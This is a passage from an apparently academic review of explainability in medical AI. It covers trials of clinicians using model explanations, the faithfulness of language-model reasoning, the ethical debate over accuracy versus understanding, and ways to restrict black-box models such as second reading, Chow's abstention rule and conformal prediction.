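Results on medical images give reasons to doubt explanations, although few of them test faithfulness separately. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of skin cancer software, warns that saliency maps are often noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a project that trained three networks to classify brain scans for Alzheimer's disease. All three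 were more than 82% accurate, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have marked some regions wrongly, and the maps alone aren't enough to tell which.

In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, radiologists trusted a prostate cancer model less after seeing its maps, because the maps located the tumours poorly. The maps may still have shown correctly which parts of the scan the model relied on, since an accurate map will miss the tumour if the model relies on the wrong part.

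### Whether clinicians catch more errors

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. The study randomly assigned 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see a model's predictions either alone (231) or with explanations (226). They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray and laboratory results, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause.

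Each clinician saw nine cases. Two came without a model, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-ray. For the biased models, they marked irrelevant features, such as low bone density in the oldest patients.

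Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The changes from it, in percentage points with 95% ranges, were:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When the model was biased, clinicians who saw its heatmap explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but they clearly did not restore the accuracy clinicians had without a model, even though the fault was visible on the screen.

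The averages also imply that, if every mistake counts equally, a model without heatmaps does more harm than good once it is biased for about 20% of patients. With heatmaps, the break-even point is about 33%, but the trial was too small to establish the difference.

The clinicians weren't radiologists. They read written cases and saw only one kind of explanation. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of them didn't know that a model could be systematically biased against some groups of patients. Training might therefore improve the result. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the trial in arguing that checking a model's outputs is a more reliable way to ensure safety than explaining them.

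Some later results are more favourable. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, first with a model's prediction and then with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The model had learned from dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations named features that dermatologists look for, which may be why they worked better than plain heatmaps. But the dermatologists were seeing the images for a second time, which could also have helped.

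In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured the effect on decisions reported an improvement. In one of those 23, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model, and 88.5% with the model and saliency maps. The maps therefore added less than a point to the accuracy reached with the model alone, and that difference wasn't statistically significant.

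Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the negative studies, clinicians accepted the model's output in 86% of the cases where it had been made wrong on purpose. The two studies in which explanations helped used designs intended to make clinicians think harder, such as giving them arguments for opposing diagnoses.

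The effect of an explanation also seems to depend on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not gain significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a study of skin conditions in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. Less experienced users may therefore benefit most from explanations and also be the most easily misled by them.

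Vendors often offer ratings of trust instead of evidence that an explanation makes a model safer. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP reports increased their trust in a model that reads heart rhythms. But more trust is good only if the model's output is right. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* cites a review of 37 studies that applied explanations to skin cancer images. Only three of them measured how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

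An explanation that makes doctors more sceptical of a model can also lead them to override correct outputs. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 patients, and an explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that doctors override from 40% to 60%. They avoid 20 more errors. If the explanation also makes them override another 2% of the 900 correct outputs, they introduce 18 new errors. The net result is two fewer errors, but the explanation could still do more harm than good if the new errors are more harmful than those avoided.

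### When a language model writes its own reasons

A language model can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which doctors find much easier to read than a heatmap. If it writes the reasons after the answer, they are a post hoc explanation and can't have influenced the answer. In chain-of-thought output, the model writes out steps before its conclusion, so the steps can affect the answer, but they may still leave out what mattered most. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) says that in medicine an explanation must reflect the real reasons for the output.

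To test whether a model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer, a hospital can add a hint to the case, such as a wrong guess by the referring doctor. If the answer changes to match the hint and the reasons don't mention it, the reasons aren't faithful. The hospital can also alter one step of the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the change, the model probably didn't depend on that step.

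The clinical experiments mostly measure whether the explanations are medically correct and whether they persuade doctors, rather than whether they make the model safer. An early study, *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023), found that written explanations made three doctors significantly more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although between 5% and 30% of the model's outputs contained potential errors.

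*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were given 20 cases each. A control group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a bare diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses or a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group given bare diagnoses.

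In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they came with a chain of thought that was also wrong, and 30.6% of the time when they came with no explanation. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that explained reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Part of the benefit of the chain of thought probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with a chain of thought and 75% without. On cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the chain of thought had no significant effect, though this comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most.

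In the chain-of-thought group, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, so the radiologists also had no chance to use sound reasoning to catch a wrong diagnosis.

A model can also support its answers by linking to sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians a language model's answers to dermatology questions, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

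When the model was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians who judged that no citation supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the citations, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, citing a real guideline can make a wrong answer look sound, and checking that the citation exists won't reveal the error.

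*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, but participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Ghassemi's criticism and the replies

In 2021, Ghassemi and colleagues argued that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour but not for deciding about one patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, a doctor often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so she relies on intuition. If a heatmap marks the kidney, she may assume the network recognised a kidney, when it may have reacted to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want rigorous validation and don't accept explanations as a substitute for it.

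Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mostly to images, where a pixel means nothing by itself. A blood glucose value is meaningful, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. The pneumonia data support them. A faithful SHAP report for an asthma patient would probably have listed asthma as lowering her risk of death, and many doctors would have objected. But their argument depends on the report being faithful, and a report is harder to judge when it divides a prediction among several related variables.

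They also point out that a hospital can have both validation and explanation, but this doesn't address the trials in which explanations failed to help doctors reject bad advice.

Hatherley and colleagues answer that objection with a trial by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who had saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who had only the black box's output, and they were better at overruling it when it was wrong. The results may differ from those of Jabbour's trial because the tasks differed. A lesion has a definite location, so a radiologist can see at once when a map highlights healthy tissue, whereas it is harder to say where on an X-ray the evidence for heart failure should be. The errors also differed, because Jabbour and colleagues built their model to make systematic ones.

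Hatherley and colleagues add that false models can still be useful, as idealisations are in science. They cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They also ask why critics hold software to a higher standard than human experts. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't justify relying on the reasons given by either software or experts.

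The case for explanations is strongest during development. An engineer can look at thousands of heatmaps, notice that many of them highlight the corner where technicians put a label, and edit the label out to test whether the model relies on it, all before any patient's care depends on her conclusion. Even if she finds no shortcuts, the model may still use some, because explanations can miss them.

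Explanations can also suggest hypotheses. If LIME marks the same brain region for all three Alzheimer's networks, a neurologist might study that region. A chemist could likewise study an element to which SHAP gives unusual weight in a synthesis model. Cinà and colleagues caution that these methods describe the model and generally aren't evidence of cause and effect, so the hypothesis needs its own experiment. If the hypothesis is wrong, the loss is limited to the money spent on that experiment.

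Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what the model used and whether a different input would have changed the result. The most dependable explanation for this purpose is a counterfactual, a small change to the input that reverses the output, because anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the changed input. If a clerk entered four prior arrests instead of one, rerunning the model with the correct number shows whether the error mattered. An approximate explanation is riskier because an appeal based on the wrong reason, as in the COMPAS dispute, can fail even if the decision was unjust.

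### What to ask the vendor to show

*From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends asking what decision any clinical tool changes and what happens when the tool is wrong. The same questions apply to an explanation, so the vendor should be able to say what a doctor should do when the explanation is bad, for example "if the map highlights skin outside the mole, ignore the output". Otherwise, each doctor has to invent a rule.

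The hospital can then ask for the following results:

| Evidence | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|
| Explanations from the same network with random weights | They look much like the real ones |
| Scores after covering the marked area and a random area of the same size | The scores fall by similar amounts |
| Explanations from a network with a planted shortcut | They don't point to the shortcut |
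| Explanations for the same case after tiny changes to it | They change although the output doesn't |
| Users' decisions with and without explanations, counted separately for right and wrong outputs | Users override no more wrong outputs, or too many right ones |
| Users' decisions with deliberately false explanations | Users are just as persuaded |

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tried a version of the last test by shuffling the reasons attached to a model's insulin doses in ten cases and giving them to clinicians without warning.

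Ten cases are too few to justify a purchase. The vendor needs about 100 decisions on wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong outputs that users override, and more if each doctor makes several of those decisions. The wrong outputs should include systematic faults like those in Jabbour's trial, as well as the model's ordinary mistakes. If the vendor has no such results, the hospital should judge the black box on its error rates alone.

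## Deciding whether proven accuracy is enough without understanding

A black box can have very low error rates even if its explanations fail all of these tests. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a hospital may then rely on the error rates alone. Those who say yes often compare the model to drugs that work for unknown reasons, or to doctors who can't fully explain their own judgements.

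### The case for accuracy

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used these drugs to argue that medical AI needs accuracy more than explainability. As summarised in *"Just" accuracy?* (Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022), which goes on to dispute it, his argument is that medical knowledge is so incomplete that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, so testing the results matters most. On this view, demanding explanations from models would be inconsistent with the rest of medicine, and it could do harm if the explainable model were less accurate. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) also describes this position as a consistency argument, because it holds models to the same standard of evidence as other medical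 interventions.

Theories that are easy to understand have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that this reasoning was wrong.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor is justified in believing a program's output if the program gives trustworthy results most of the time. If software for setting chemotherapy doses has such a record, she is justified in believing that today's dose is right, even though she can't follow the calculation. The evidence that a program is reliable comes from outside it and includes comparisons with known answers and real data, checks that a result isn't an artefact of the model, the program's past successes and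 failures, and expert judgement.

Being right most of the time is too weak a standard for a high-stakes decision. Software that gets 99% of chemotherapy doses right may still poison one patient in a hundred. How reliable it has to be depends on how bad its errors would be, which reliabilism doesn't cover. Durán and Jongsma claim only that reliability justifies believing an output. Acting on it takes further deliberation about what would be good for the patient.

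They also argue that transparency doesn't solve the problem, because a second algorithm that explains the first is itself opaque. This is a fair objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to a points score, which needs no second algorithm. Their main objection to interpretable models is that building them might defeat the purpose of using AI. Rudin's examples of simple models that match the accuracy of black boxes are a good answer to that.

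### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can insist on a fixed version of an algorithm, but its patients will still change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that correctly learns to predict severe cancer in patients from one postcode because there is a toxic factory nearby. Five years later the factory has closed, and the model's outputs may be leading to unnecessary operations on people who live there. This overtreatment is hard to spot because patients who had harmless tumours removed appear to have been treated successfully.

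A model's reliability also varies between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Drugs have a similar problem, since patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trials. But unlike a drug's effect, a model's accuracy can also change when a hospital replaces its scanner.

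If vendors want the same treatment as drug companies, they should also have to run randomised trials. Hildt describes a neural network in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher to possible cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, it found more arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. But in a randomised trial with live calls, the alerts didn't significantly increase the number of arrests that dispatchers recognised, and a drug with that result would not count as proven. The dispatchers seem to have largely ignored the alerts. Nobody has studied why, though Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations and the many false alarms may have contributed.

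Regulators also approve a drug for a particular condition. Supporters of the accuracy view answer the pneumonia and asthma case in a similar way, saying the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision nobody had tested it for. This is true, but without a readable model, a trial might have revealed the danger only after asthma patients had been harmed.

Véliz and colleagues add that how aspirin works is a fact of nature, while how an algorithm works depends on people. A hospital can ask for an interpretable model, which it can't do with a drug like lithium, so a vendor who never tried to build one can't justify that by comparing its model to a drug. Cinà and colleagues suggest that radiography machines are a better comparison. Only specialists may operate them, because controlling the ways they can fail requires some knowledge of how they work.

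### Whether doctors are black boxes too

In *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence*, Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues (2025), several of whom are infectious disease doctors, discuss the argument that doctors' reasoning is as opaque as a model's, which they consider incomplete. An experienced doctor responds to subtle cues, sometimes without being aware of them, and can't fully describe how she reached a diagnosis. According to the argument, if hospitals trust her because she is usually right, they should trust a model for the same reason.

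Colleagues can ask a doctor what she made of the patient's recent trip abroad, and she can change her mind if she hadn't heard about it. Many models have no input for such a fact. But a model is easier to test than a doctor on the inputs it does accept. An engineer can change the patient's age and rerun the model a thousand times, whereas a doctor can only guess what she would have decided about an older patient. The reasons she gives may also differ from the ones that led to her decision, as Hatherley and colleagues observed.

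Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. If two dermatologists each miss 10% of melanomas and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. A network that misses 10% will still miss 10% if it is run twice. In practice, doctors' errors overlap, so a second opinion helps less than this. A model's errors can overlap with people's too. In the Copenhagen trial, the dispatchers and the network missed the same patients, though the network missed fewer of them.

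Unlike a doctor, a model can't be held responsible for its mistakes. Some critics fear that nobody will be responsible for a wrong output, because the doctor couldn't have understood it. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are already responsible for how they use MRI scanners, which they can't fully explain either. That is reasonable for errors that a trained user could notice. If the doctor couldn't have noticed the fault however careful she was, it would be fairer to blame the people who tested the model and chose to buy it.

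None of this shows that doctors are more accurate. London writes in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability and underestimate the value of statistical methods. This is another reason to measure doctors' error rates as well as the model's.

### What doctors and patients can do with understanding

Rudin argues that people need to combine a model's output with outside facts, and this can affect whether a patient should be treated. Suppose a model gives a patient in septic shock a 20% risk of a fungal infection of the blood. Her doctor knows that she carries the fungus, which we'll assume triples the odds. If the model didn't use this fact, her risk is about 43%. If it did, her risk is still 20%, and raising it would count the same fact twice. With a treatment threshold of 30%, the doctor should treat her in the first case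 but not in the second.

Giacobbe and colleagues describe a real model of this kind, a neural network that used routine laboratory results and whether the patient had previously carried the fungus *Candida* to separate fungal from bacterial infections. Across more than 12,000 infections, its sensitivity was 70% and its specificity 58%. The researchers say that none of them could predict a fungal infection from platelet counts and other nonspecific laboratory results. A doctor using the network would know that carrying the fungus was one of its inputs, but not how much it had contributed to a patient's result.

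A hospital could get around this without understanding the model. It could count how many carriers with a predicted risk of 20% turned out to be infected, and correct the prediction accordingly. But this takes many similar patients, so it won't work for something a doctor sees once a year.

A model's accuracy also doesn't settle what patients and doctors should value. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a model that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a baby's predicted risk is high, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the same prediction and believe they are putting safety first.

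The problem is worse if the model recommends a treatment. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The patient can't tell whether the recommendation assumes that she would accept severe pain in exchange for a longer life. Durán and Jongsma think the real problem is a lack of choice, and want such systems to list several treatments with their risks and side effects. This would help, but the order of the list may still reflect someone else's priorities. It would be better for the model to predict survival and side effects separately for each treatment, so that the patient can weigh them herself without necessarily knowing how the model made its predictions.

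### Fair allocation of scarce treatments

Rueda and colleagues think explanations are especially important when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. They distinguish *outcome-oriented justice*, which depends on an allocation's results, from *procedural justice*, which also depends on whether the process was fair. Accuracy matters most for results, because a bad transplant match wastes an organ that could have saved someone else. For the process to be fair, people must also be able to check the decision for bias and hold someone accountable for it.

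Their main example is liver transplantation. Many countries rank patients with a score called MELD, which uses three blood measurements to predict who will die soonest without a transplant. The UK's system uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient. It is harder to follow, but people can still work out how much each variable counts. Neural networks can predict more accurately how well a particular liver will do in a particular patient, but they don't show the weight of each variable. Even if developers leave out ethnicity and place of residence, a combination of clinical variables may stand in for them.

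A hospital can compare how often patients from different groups with the same medical need receive a liver. That may reveal discrimination, but it won't tell a patient why someone else got the liver she needed. On the other hand, refusing a more accurate network would mean more failed transplants.

Rueda and colleagues don't rule out black boxes. They are less worried when there are enough livers for all compatible patients and the model only helps decide who gets which one than when some patients will get nothing. The same distinction applies to deciding who gets an intensive care bed first, although being second in line is a serious disadvantage if a patient may die while waiting. Hospitals should also explain why they adopted the model and what ethical criteria guide the allocation, even if they can't explain a particular prediction.

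### What two citizens' juries chose

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, asked members of the public to make this choice. In February 2019 they organised two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 jurors selected to roughly match the English population. Over five days the jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios in groups and voted anonymously.

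The scenarios were diagnosing a stroke, matching donor kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and a criminal justice decision that depended on the risk of reoffending. In each one, the jurors chose between three systems. System A was less accurate than human experts but fully explained its decisions. System B was as accurate as experts and showed which variables mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than experts and gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

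| | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors mostly thought saving lives mattered more than knowing the reasons. One group compared being offered a kidney to winning the lottery, where nobody cares what order the balls came out in. In the other scenarios, people could use an explanation to improve their next job application or change their behaviour, and jurors worried more about biased data.

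The kidney vote is awkward for Rueda and colleagues because it concerns the kind of decision for which they most want explanations. They cite the result, along with a study by Nussberger and colleagues that found similar preferences, but say a vote can't settle an ethical dispute. They could also have questioned how the jurors imagined the situation. The lottery comparison is about a patient who receives a kidney, but a patient who was passed over would have more reason to ask why.

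The juries have other limitations. The researchers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems, and the jurors didn't have to decide whether to believe a vendor's figures. The witnesses may also have influenced the results. The medical ones included a patient waiting for a kidney, whereas those in the other scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts, not people affected by the decisions. Doctors may value explanations differently from patients. Van der Veer and colleagues mention a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, although they weren't asked whether they would give up accuracy for it.

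### Who decides how much evidence is enough

*Inductive risk* is the risk of accepting a claim that is false or rejecting one that is true. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements, because evidence never makes a claim certain and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be much surer that a drug isn't toxic than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Heather Douglas later extended the argument to choices made earlier in research, such as how to classify ambiguous evidence.

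Both kinds of judgement go into a medical model. By the earlier rule of 3L/b, a vendor who stops testing after 3,000 clean cases has in effect assumed that a severe failure outweighs at most 1,000 ordinary gains, and a hospital may disagree. Counting possible pneumonia as pneumonia in the Mount Sinai X-rays also involved a value judgement. Labelling like this tends to produce a model that misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

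With a black box, it can be hard to tell that anyone made these judgements, let alone who. Véliz and colleagues note that even a diagnostic model may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy body. A vendor can let the hospital set the decision threshold by providing calibrated probabilities, but the labels and the amount of testing still reflect the vendor's choices.

Interpretable models can also contain hidden value judgements. A doctor can read every item in a points score without learning how its developers defined the disease. Black-box and interpretable models therefore both need documentation of their labels, thresholds and test plan, and of who approved them.

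### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

In science, a model's output may be only the start of an investigation. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the traditional distinction between the *context of discovery*, where scientists come up with a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, where they show that it is true. He argues that opacity is mainly a problem in the context of justification.

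In one of his examples, mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometric properties and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then identified the three geometric properties that the predictions depended on most and used them to formulate a conjecture. That accuracy would be poor for many diagnoses, but it was enough to show that the connection was worth investigating. Nobody needed to understand the network, because its accuracy played no part in proving the result.

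Duede puts medical diagnosis in the context of justification because a high-stakes decision is based on the model's output. He also thinks good results on test data usually fall short of the standard of proof in most sciences. London would reply that testing is often the best proof available in medicine. They are partly talking about different fields, since doctors usually can't demand the kind of proof that mathematicians can.

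Even in medicine, the same model's output can be either a hypothesis to test or the only justification for a decision. If the network flags a mole and the dermatologist takes a biopsy, the biopsy tests the hypothesis. But when a patient goes home because the network cleared the mole, the clinic is relying on the output alone. A clinic might therefore trust the network to suggest extra biopsies long before trusting it to rule out cancer.

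### When each argument holds

The argument for relying on proven accuracy holds if the hospital has tested the current version of the model on patients like its own, for the same decision and with enough cases for the stakes. The model must also do better than the alternative when staff use it, which the Copenhagen network failed to do. If an interpretable model does equally well, accuracy is no reason to choose the black box. The argument is most convincing when patients are dying under current care and outcomes are known quickly enough for the hospital to stop using the model if it gets worse.

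The argument for understanding is strongest when testing reveals least, either because failures are too rare to count or because the model may face conditions that no test included. Understanding also matters when doctors know important facts that the model lacks, which may happen often. It matters too when patients compete for the same treatment, or when the right choice depends on personal values, as in selecting embryos or withdrawing life support. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

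A hospital may need to understand a model's predictions but have no way to do so. If no interpretable model is nearly as accurate as the black box and the post hoc explanations fail their tests, the hospital can only choose between the black box, perhaps in a restricted role, and whatever it would do otherwise. Refusing the black box is then justified only if the alternative is likely to do less harm, or is fairer to patients by enough to make up for its extra errors.

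## Restricting a model instead of rejecting it

A hospital that can't justify relying on a black box may still be able to use it in a narrower role. Every restriction stops some failures and lets others through. From strongest to weakest, the main ones are:

| Restriction | Failures it stops | Failures it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of every output | Any error the check can detect | Errors that the check and the model share |
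| Use only for ranking or second reading | Most errors that would do harm if the model decided alone | Delays for patients ranked low, and correct flags that people dismiss |
| Limits on admissible inputs | Errors on kinds of case that someone thought to exclude | Errors on ordinary cases and on unforeseen ones |
| Abstention | Errors on cases where the model's confidence is low | Confident errors |
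| Human review | Errors that the reviewer notices | Plausible errors, and cases the model failed to flag |
| Staged release with a stopping rule | A high failure rate that would have continued | Every failure before the stop |

The order is only a rough guide, since a careful reviewer can catch more than a poor check.

### Checks and second readings

An independent check is hard to apply to every output. To check the cleared moles as thoroughly as the flagged ones, the clinic would have to biopsy everyone, so the network would not reduce the number of biopsies. A full check is most practical when testing an answer is much easier than finding one. A chemist can test ten proposed compounds, for instance, but not the million that the model searched.

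If the network only sets the order in which the dermatologist looks at the photographs, its errors cause delays. The delays are harmless if she finishes the list the same day, but serious if the list takes months.

Several versions of second reading have been tried in breast screening. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a preset level, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore add cases to the discussion but not remove any.

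The AI had more influence in the Swedish MASAI trial, where it sent most mammograms to one radiologist instead of the usual two and also advised the radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

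People can also dismiss a second reader that is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which covers 50,000 British women, a radiologist and an AI were about as accurate as two radiologists. But the readers who settled disagreements overruled the AI on some women who later turned out to have cancer. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had flagged 13 of these and missed the other 32.

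### Limits on admissible inputs

A hospital can list the cases a model may handle, for example by age, type of scanner or medical history, and use software to exclude the rest. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* studied women with earlier breast surgery or metal clips from a biopsy. Of 18 cancers found after a negative screening, the AI had marked the right place in only 3.

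That isn't enough to show that surgery or clips confuse the tool. The radiologists had also missed all 18 cancers, so these were hard cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of a Google system in ordinary British screening, found that the system detected 25% of cancers that radiologists had missed, which isn't clearly better than 3 in 18. But a hospital could still exclude these women until it has more data, since this has little downside if radiologists read their mammograms anyway.

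### Abstention and Chow's rule

A model can also abstain, which means it passes a case to a person. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a referral costs d. If the model's most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referring the case is cheaper when

1 − p > d, which rearranges to p < 1 − d.

Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970, says when a model should refer a case to a person: when the probability of its most likely answer is below 1 − d, where d is how bad a referral is as a fraction of how bad an error is. If an error is as bad as 20 referrals, d is 0.05 and the model should refer any case in which that probability is below 0.95. The value of d has to include the person's mistakes as well as her time. If her time counts for 0.02 and she gets 3% of the referred cases wrong, d is 0.05.

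Raising the cut-off lowers the error rate, but the model then answers fewer cases. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, a model with calibrated probabilities gives a top probability of 0.99 for 600 cases, 0.96 for 200, 0.90 for 100, 0.75 for 60 and 0.60 for 40.

| Refer cases below | Cases answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost if d is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% | 55 |
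| 0.70 | 960 | 39 | 4.1% | 41 |
| 0.80 | 900 | 24 | 2.7% | 29 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 14 | 1.8% | 24 |
| 0.98 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 26 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | – | 50 |

Raising the cut-off from 0.95 to 0.98 avoids eight errors but adds 200 referrals. That is 25 extra referrals for each error avoided, and an error is only as bad as 20 referrals.

This version of the rule treats a missed melanoma and a needless biopsy as equally bad. Suppose instead that a needless biopsy is as bad as 5 referrals and a missed melanoma is as bad as 45, which keeps the earlier ratio of nine to one. For a mole with melanoma probability p, the expected harm, measured in referrals, is 45p for clearing it, 5(1 − p) for flagging it and 1 for referring it. The network should therefore clear moles with a melanoma probability below about 2%, flag those above 80% and refer the rest.

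If there isn't time to check every doubtful case, it is best to check those closest to the decision threshold. Kang and colleagues tested this on hypothetical crystals, using a slower physical simulation as the check. When they had computing time to check only 10% of the crystals, choosing the most promising ones gave at most 4% of the benefit of checking them all, because a laboratory would have tried those crystals anyway. Choosing the crystals nearest the threshold gave 76–78% of the benefit on average.

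Chow's rule depends on good probability estimates. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that they needn't be exact, because the rule only uses which side of the cut-off a case falls on. But *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that the rule does badly when the estimates are far off. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids relying on them by capping the share of each class that the model may refer.

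### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to decide when to refer without trusting the model's probabilities. It gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. For the mole network, the steps are:

1. Collect n moles with known diagnoses that the network hasn't trained on. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the network did badly.
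3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q. With 99 moles, q is the 90th score.
4. For a new mole, keep every diagnosis that the network gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of 30% or more. A mole with a 45% chance of melanoma gets both "melanoma" and "benign", so the clinic refers it. A mole with a 4% chance gets only "benign".

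If the new mole is like the 99 calibration moles, its score is equally likely to be in any position when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct diagnosis. This guarantee holds for any model, however opaque, but a poor model produces more sets that include both diagnoses.

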